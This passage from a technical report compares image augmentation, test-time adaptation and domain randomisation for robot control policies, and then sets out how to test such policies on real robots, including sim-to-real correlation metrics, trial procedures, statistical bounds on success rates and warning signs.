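| Simulated arm, all dynamics changed | 56% | 50% | 48% | 76% |

PAD did best in every row. The tablecloth also increased friction, so PAD's lead there may come partly from adapting to new dynamics. The rates have standard errors of up to 10 points, so the smaller leads could be due to chance.

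Adaptation can also ruin a working policy. In a 3D maze game with new textures and lighting, the agent trained with inverse dynamics prediction averaged 14 over four tests without adaptation and −482 with it. When the second task was instead to predict how far an image had been rotated, adaptation raised the average from −114 to 78. Hansen and colleagues suggest that predicting actions suits motor control, while predicting rotation suits tasks that require an understanding of the scene. Because PAD keeps changing the encoder after training, the agent needs to be tested while it adapts.

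PAD is also less effective than augmentation when the designer has guessed the change correctly. When video replaced the sky, PAD's average score over five control tasks was 660, compared with 810 for SODA with overlay.

PIE-G uses an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The photographs show objects under many kinds of light and against many backgrounds, so the encoder depends less on the training scene. In scores collected by Ma and colleagues for video backgrounds, PIE-G scored higher than SVEA on the ball-in-cup task (922 against 871) but much lower on cart-pole swing-up (597 against 782). The camera tests in LIBERO-Plus showed that pretraining does not make a robot robust to every change either.

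### How domain randomisation compares with image augmentation

Domain randomisation means varying a simulator's settings during training, whether they control colours, cameras or physics. Image augmentation changes the picture after the simulator or camera has produced it, so the two methods have different requirements and can cover different changes.

| | Image augmentation | Domain randomisation |
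|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Stored images, including those from a real camera | A simulator with adjustable settings |
| Main cost | Extra image processing | New experience under many settings |
| Appearance | Colours, textures, backgrounds, small shifts and tilts | The same, plus realistic shadows and camera movement if the simulator renders them |
| Dynamics | No | Yes |
| Layouts and goals | No | Yes, if the simulator can vary them and calculate the reward |

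Like strong augmentation, randomisation makes learning harder as the variety grows, and it can be difficult to tune. Hansen and colleagues first trained on the same range of colours as their test, but learning did not converge, so they narrowed it. Over nine control tasks with new colours, the resulting agent averaged 464, against 467 for plain SAC. With video backgrounds, which the random colours did not resemble, the agent did slightly worse than plain SAC (470 against 497 over eight tasks). In the 3D maze, randomisation needed twice as many training episodes.

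Domain randomisation can vary physics and layouts, which image augmentation can't, and this is a reason to use it for those changes. It isn't necessarily the better choice for changes in appearance, since overlaying photographs on the agent's images worked better than domain randomisation in Hansen and Wang's cube-pushing task.

A developer with a good simulator can randomise its physics and layouts and also augment the images it produces. Without a simulator, the developer has to vary the real task. The cube-pushing robot, for example, could train with cubes of several weights, on surfaces with different friction, and with the disc in a new place for each attempt.

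## Testing a policy before it is deployed on a real robot

Augmented images, randomised physics and varied layouts prepare a policy for changes its developer has thought of. A real workplace also brings unexpected changes, so the policy needs trials on the robot itself. Most published evidence, including Hansen and Wang's cube-pushing results for SODA, comes from simulation.

### What real use adds to benchmark conditions

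Many benchmark tests change only the colours or only the background, but a robot that moves to another room can face several changes at once, such as a new lamp, a new table and a slightly different camera mount.

**Sensor faults.** In *Now You See That*, Sun, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk using a stereo depth camera, which estimates distance by comparing the views from two lenses. The camera leaves holes in the image where a surface is visible to only one lens or has too little texture to match. Its errors also grow with distance. Sun and colleagues added both faults to their simulated images. They also simulated dead pixels, distance readings up to 10% too long or too short, and a camera mounted up to 5 cm and about 6 degrees out of place on each axis.

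Camera images reach the policy after a delay, during which the scene keeps moving. If a camera takes 30 images a second, a three-frame delay lasts 0.1 seconds, and a cube sliding at 0.5 m/s is then 5 cm away from where the policy sees it. Sun and colleagues trained with delays of two to four frames.

Simulators simplify what happens when objects touch. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a simulator with rigid objects and simplified shapes, which leaves out bending, small contacts and variations in friction. They tuned the simulated arm until its gripper stayed within about 2 cm of the real one when both replayed the same commands. That is close enough for pushing a drawer shut, but their hardest task was putting a peg 2 cm wide into a hole 2.25 cm wide, which leaves just over a millimetre on each side. A policy with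 visual feedback can correct some of the error as the arm moves, yet the best one succeeded in only 42.5% of real attempts.

**Unfamiliar objects.** A robot that trained on toy vegetables may meet a glove, which needs a different grip.

A real robot that fails may break itself, damage the object it is handling or injure someone. Developers can therefore run fewer trials than in simulation, and a rare failure can matter more than the average score.

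### What trials on physical robots have found

To isolate the effect of augmentation, a researcher has to train the same policy with and without it and run both on the robot. Four studies with hardware tests approximate this comparison, some more closely than others.

Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2023) trained a real robot arm to point the camera on its tip at a red circle on a monitor. Their method, MaDi, adds a small network that darkens parts of each image before the actor and critic receive it. The critic's loss trains this network, so it learns to keep visible the parts needed to predict the return. The agents were trained with a plain screen behind the circle and tested with videos playing there instead.

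The researchers trained each of four methods five times. Each evaluation consisted of ten attempts, two with each of five videos. They reported the reward per step, which ranges from 0 to 4, instead of a success rate. The table gives the reward near the end of an attempt. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Method | Plain screen | Video background | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
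| SAC | 1.38 | 0.32 | 23% |
| RAD (random crops) | 1.32 | 0.24 | 18% |
| SVEA (overlay) | 1.18 | 0.47 | 40% |
| MaDi (overlay) | 1.95 | 0.74 | 38% |

MaDi earned the most reward both on the plain screen and with video backgrounds, but it kept about the same share of its reward as SVEA when the background changed. Its lead with video backgrounds therefore came mainly from performing better on the plain screen.

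Of the tests here, the comparison between SVEA and SAC comes closest to testing strong augmentation on hardware. SVEA scored 0.15 higher with videos, which is only about one standard error if the published ranges are standard errors. Grooten and colleagues tested MaDi without overlay only in simulation, where removing it lowered the average video_hard score from 664 to 183. Plain SAC scored 175, so the mask helped little without the varied backgrounds that augmentation provided during training. The hardware test was also narrow, because it changed the picture on the monitor but kept the camera, room and physics the same.

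Shi and colleagues' method, RL-Co, combines real and simulated training for VLAs. The model first learns from demonstrations of both kinds. It then practises in simulation by reinforcement learning, while a second loss keeps its actions close to the real demonstrations:

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\beta\,L_{\text{real demonstrations}}$$

They tested one trained policy per method on a real arm. These are the success rates for π0.5:

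| Task | Trials per method | Real demonstrations only | Real and simulated demonstrations | RL-Co |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a bowl | 64 | 71.9% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Push the named cube | 60 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| Open a drawer | 20 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |
| Close a drawer | 20 | 35.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| **Mean** | | **26.7%** | **45.9%** | **66.1%** |

With OpenVLA, the three means were 9.1%, 40.0% and 64.0%. The gain in opening the drawer is far too large to be chance. On the bowl task, RL-Co had six more successes in 64 attempts than real demonstrations alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

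Shi and colleagues also repeated the bowl task with kinds of object absent from the real demonstrations and, separately, with the gripper starting 5 cm away from its usual position and turned by 30 degrees. In both tests, the success rate fell a lot for the policy trained only on real demonstrations and fell least for RL-Co. They report these results only in a chart.

RL-Co does not rely on image augmentation, but Shi and colleagues tested augmentation as an alternative. They used a video model to make 1,000 altered versions of the real demonstrations and trained π0.5 on these together with the originals. The resulting policy succeeded in 43 of 64 attempts at the bowl task, compared with 46 without the altered versions. This comparison isolates the effect of augmentation on a real robot, and it showed no benefit. However, the test scene looked the same as in the demonstrations, so the test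 did not measure robustness to a changed scene. A policy trained on heavily randomised simulated scenes, with no real data, succeeded in seven of 64 attempts.

The humanoid study by Sun and colleagues has the highest success rates. They trained a first policy in simulation with exact terrain heights, then trained a second policy to copy the first one's actions using augmented depth images as input. They added a consistency loss like SODA's to the second policy's training. The second policy ran on the real robot without further training.

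| Real-world test | Successes |
|---|---|
| Outdoor stairs, up | 15 of 15 |
| Outdoor stairs, down | 13 of 15 |
| Platform, up | 15 of 15 |
| Platform, down | 15 of 15 |
| Staircase of more than 30 steps | 15 of 15 |
| Wide gap | 15 of 15 |
| **Total** | **88 of 90** |

Both failures happened on the way down the stairs. Sun and colleagues explain that gravity turns a small misstep into a fall, and that the edge of the current step partly hides the next foothold, where the depth camera is least accurate. In simulation, the policy had succeeded on 98.6% of descents. If that rate held on real stairs, the chance of two or more failures in 15 trials would be about 2%. But this was the worst of six tests, and the chance that at least one of six would go this badly is about 10%, so the evidence that the policy does worse on real stairs than in simulation is only suggestive.

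Sun and colleagues measured the effect of augmentation only in simulation. To make that test more realistic, they trained a separate network to give simulated depth images the faults of real ones. The success rate was 98.9% with the full set of augmentations and 43.0% with only simple noise and missing pixels. Leaving out the holes produced by stereo matching lowered the rate by 8.5 percentage points, while leaving out random convolution lowered it by two, so imitating the actual sensor's faults helped more than a generic distortion. No policy trained without the full augmentation ran on the real robot, so the 88 successes cannot be credited to augmentation alone.

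*DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025) has the weakest hardware evidence. It uses a depth image to decide which parts of the colour image to hide, because new colours and lighting should not change the distance to an object. In the hardest version of four simulated tasks, DeGuV kept 80% of its training score, compared with 25% for MaDi and 24% for SVEA. Pham and colleagues then ran the policy on a real arm that had to lift a cube, but they describe this as a demonstration and give no number of trials or success rate. They did not compare DeGuV with a version trained without augmentation, even in simulation. They also had to filter noise out of the real depth images, and simulated depth images don't contain this noise unless someone adds it.

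### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Trials on real robots are slow, so developers want to choose between policies in simulation. Researchers check whether this is reliable by running several policies in both settings and comparing the scores.

The most common measure is the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 when the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line. *SimFoundry* (2026) points out that it does not directly check the ranking of the policies, and adds the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If policy i has a real score $x_i$ and a simulated score $y_i$, the MMRV for N policies is

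$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{j\,:\,\text{order of } i,j \text{ differs}}|x_i-x_j|$$

For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real scores within any pair that the simulator puts in the wrong order, or zero if there is no such pair. A third measure, the mean bias error, is the average simulated score minus the average real one. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), on simulated tests of surgical robots, uses it to check whether a simulator overestimates or underestimates real scores.

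Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 40% of real attempts:

| Simulated scores | r | MMRV | Mean bias error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 50%, 10% | 1.00 | 0 | −30 points |
| 50%, 60%, 10% | 0.93 | 0.07 | −30 points |

The first simulator ranks the policies perfectly but understates every success rate by 30 percentage points. The second has a correlation of 0.93, but a developer who relied on it would deploy the wrong policy. A simulator can therefore have a high correlation and still rank the wrong policy first or predict success rates that are far off.

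Several recent papers report strong correlations between policies' scores in simulation and their real-world results. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports r = 0.989 between eight policies' scores in a learned simulator and their results on a real-world leaderboard, and the agreement improved with more trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports r = 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations on four tasks, using the same 20 starting arrangements in both settings. Those arrangements came from the simulator's training distribution, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar scenes.

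These figures come from the simulators' developers, and some of the checks against real robots are very small. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares simulated and real results for three policies on a single task, and explains that a simulated scene is hard to recreate precisely in the real world.

A simulation can also rank policies well while giving biased success rates. In *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs real scenes in simulation, success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation than in reality, except in one case where they were equal. The ranking of the policies stayed the same. The humanoid, by contrast, had a higher success rate when descending stairs in simulation than on real stairs.

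The most useful evidence for visual robustness comes from *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which compares three existing simulators on the same basis. The study tested five vision-language-action models (VLAs) on nine table-top tasks, with 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. The table gives the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results for each kind of change. "Visual" covers blur, contrast and lighting.

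| Simulator | Visual | Layout | Instruction wording | Unseen objects | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | Not tested | 0.40 |

VLA-Arena predicted the effect of new wording almost perfectly but barely predicted the effect of visual changes. Under visual changes, its ranking of the models had zero rank correlation with their ranking on the real robot. It ranked GR00T N1.7, the best model on the real robot, fourth and π0-FAST, the worst, second. SIMPLER had the lowest average correlation but the highest for visual changes. A developer who wants to predict robustness to a new lamp therefore needs a simulator that has been checked on new lighting, not just one with a good average.

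These correlations are uncertain. With only five policies, a random ranking would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. For each kind of change, each policy made five real attempts per task, or about 45 over nine tasks. At a success rate of 50%, that gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, enough to reorder policies of similar quality.

The trials on the real robot also indicated which changes do most harm. For each model, the researchers scored the least harmful change 0 and the most harmful 1. Unseen objects averaged 1.00, new layouts 0.68, new wording 0.24 and visual changes 0.01. Visual changes, which are the kind that image augmentation imitates, therefore harmed these models least. However, the test did not include camera position, which caused some of the worst failures in LIBERO-Plus, and smaller networks trained from scratch may be more sensitive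 to light and colour.

In REALM, light fine-tuning on simulator data improved the prediction, raising the mean correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. Without it, a model probably fails partly because it has not been trained on the simulator's graphics. REALM warns that too much fine-tuning can hide weaknesses, because the model may memorise fixed movements.

None of these studies includes DMControl-GB, the benchmark used for most of the reported scores for SODA, SVEA and later methods. The studies also do not test real versions of its simulated walking figures and swinging poles, so its scores are evidence about the methods but cannot be used to predict how a particular robot will perform.

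### A test procedure

As with simulated tests, the developer should fix the conditions and the number of attempts in advance, and also define success. Shi and colleagues, for example, counted an attempt at the bowl task only if the robot released the object inside the bowl. The plan also needs limits on speed and force, and a rule for stopping. Grooten and colleagues kept their arm inside a fixed safe region. The trials can then go from the familiar to the unfamiliar:

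1. **Baseline.** Run the policy in its training conditions, from many different starting positions. If it is unreliable here, later failures will be impossible to interpret.
2. **One change at a time.** Change the lamp, the background, the camera angle, the delay, the surface and the object separately, at the sizes listed in the test plan. Repeat a few baseline trials between blocks, in case the camera slips or a motor warms up.
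3. **Combinations.** Start with changes that are likely to occur together, such as a new table and a new lamp, then apply all of them, and check whether success falls further than the separate results would predict.
4. **Unplanned conditions.** Ask someone who did not build the system to arrange the scene, or run the robot under supervision where it will work. The developer should not adjust the policy between these trials.

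Two policies being compared should start from the same positions, and their trials should alternate. Otherwise one policy may get easier starts or better light. Shi and colleagues placed objects on a 5 cm grid so that every method faced the same arrangements.

Testers should record the cause of each failure as well as count the failures. The log should include the images, the commands, their times and the point where the attempt went wrong. Five categories cover most cases: the policy misjudged the scene, the command came too late, the contact went wrong, the robot pursued the wrong target, or the equipment failed. A second person can sort some of the recordings without knowing which policy produced them. If the two people often disagree, the categories are too vague.

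When the cause of a failure is unclear, replaying the stored images through the policy can help identify it. If the policy chooses a sensible action for the clean scene but a wrong one for the same arrangement under the new lamp, the error is in how it processes the image. If both actions are sensible but the cube still slips away, the problem is the delay, the motors or the contact.

### How many trials are enough

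Twenty successes in 20 attempts do not establish a success rate of 100%. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of 20 successes is $p^{20}$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p that would make this result only 5% likely:

$$p^{20}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.861$$

So the data are compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. A robot with that rate would fail about 28 times in 200 attempts. The table gives the same bound for other results, calculated from the binomial distribution.

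| Attempts | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 61% | 49% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% | 72% |
| 50 | 94% | 91% | 88% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% | 94% |

To support a claim of at least 95%, a policy needs 59 successes in a row. A claim of at least 99% needs 299.

For the humanoid, 15 successes in 15 attempts give a lower bound of 82% on the success rate, and 13 in 15 give 64%. Pooling all 90 trials gives a lower bound of 93%, which applies only if the robot meets the six kinds of terrain equally often. For a robot that mostly walks down stairs, the 64% bound should be used.

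The bound covers only the tested conditions, so 20 successes under one lamp are no evidence of how the policy will perform under another. The attempts must also vary in the ways that real use will. If the cube starts in the same place each time, 20 attempts may provide little more information than one. Shi and colleagues made 20 attempts at each drawer task, using each of ten starting arrangements twice, which provides less information than 20 different arrangements would.

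A small published spread can also mislead. OpenVLA, trained only on real demonstrations, succeeded at the bowl task in two of 32 attempts in each of two sessions, which Shi and colleagues report as 6.3% ± 0.0. The spread is zero because both sessions had the same success rate, but the true rate could still differ from 6.3%.

Comparing two policies takes more trials than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%, a developer needs about 200 attempts with each policy. Testing both policies from the same starting positions can reduce this number, because only the starts where one succeeds and the other fails distinguish them. If policy A succeeds in six of seven such starts and policy B in the other one, two equally good policies would still produce a split at least that uneven 12.5% of the time.

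### Warning signs

An average success rate can mislead on a real robot, as it can on a benchmark. Suppose a robot makes 20 attempts with its camera in each of five positions and fails ten times in total. Its success rate is 90%, but if all ten failures come from one position, the rate there is only 50%, and the robot is not ready to work with the camera there. Testers should therefore count failures by condition before they look at the total.

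| Warning sign | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High simulated robustness, but real failures concentrated in one camera position | The object is out of view, the calibration is wrong, or training did not cover that view | Check the picture and the calibration first. Then train with real or simulated camera movement, or fix the camera elsewhere, and repeat the tests there. |
| The robot reaches the object under every lamp but drops or misses it on contact | The physics differ from training | Measure friction and weight, then vary them in training or add real demonstrations. More image augmentation is unlikely to help. |
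| Failures increase when the robot or the object moves faster | Delay | Measure the time from image to movement. Reduce it, or train with the measured delay. |
| The robot still succeeds, but more slowly | The changed image is already disturbing its actions | Record completion times and test a stronger version of the change before approving the policy. |
| The robot moves skilfully to the wrong object or to the target's old place | It has learned the wrong cue | Vary the target and its position in training. Do not count the attempt as a vision failure. |
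| The simulator and the robot rank the policies differently | The simulator is not a reliable guide for this change | Choose between policies by real trials until the simulator has passed a check on that kind of change. |
| Baseline success falls during the day | The light, the camera mount or the hardware has changed | Stop, recalibrate, and repeat the trials since the last good baseline. |

Grooten and colleagues observed the fourth sign in their tests. With videos on the screen, the arm moved towards the circle more slowly under every method, although with MaDi it often still reached a good final position. Recording only the final position would not have revealed the slower movement.

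After any retraining, the earlier successes no longer count, because a different policy achieved them. The developer should repeat the baseline and every safety-critical condition, including those that the old policy passed. The final check needs to use camera positions, objects and lighting that the developer did not use to guide the retraining.
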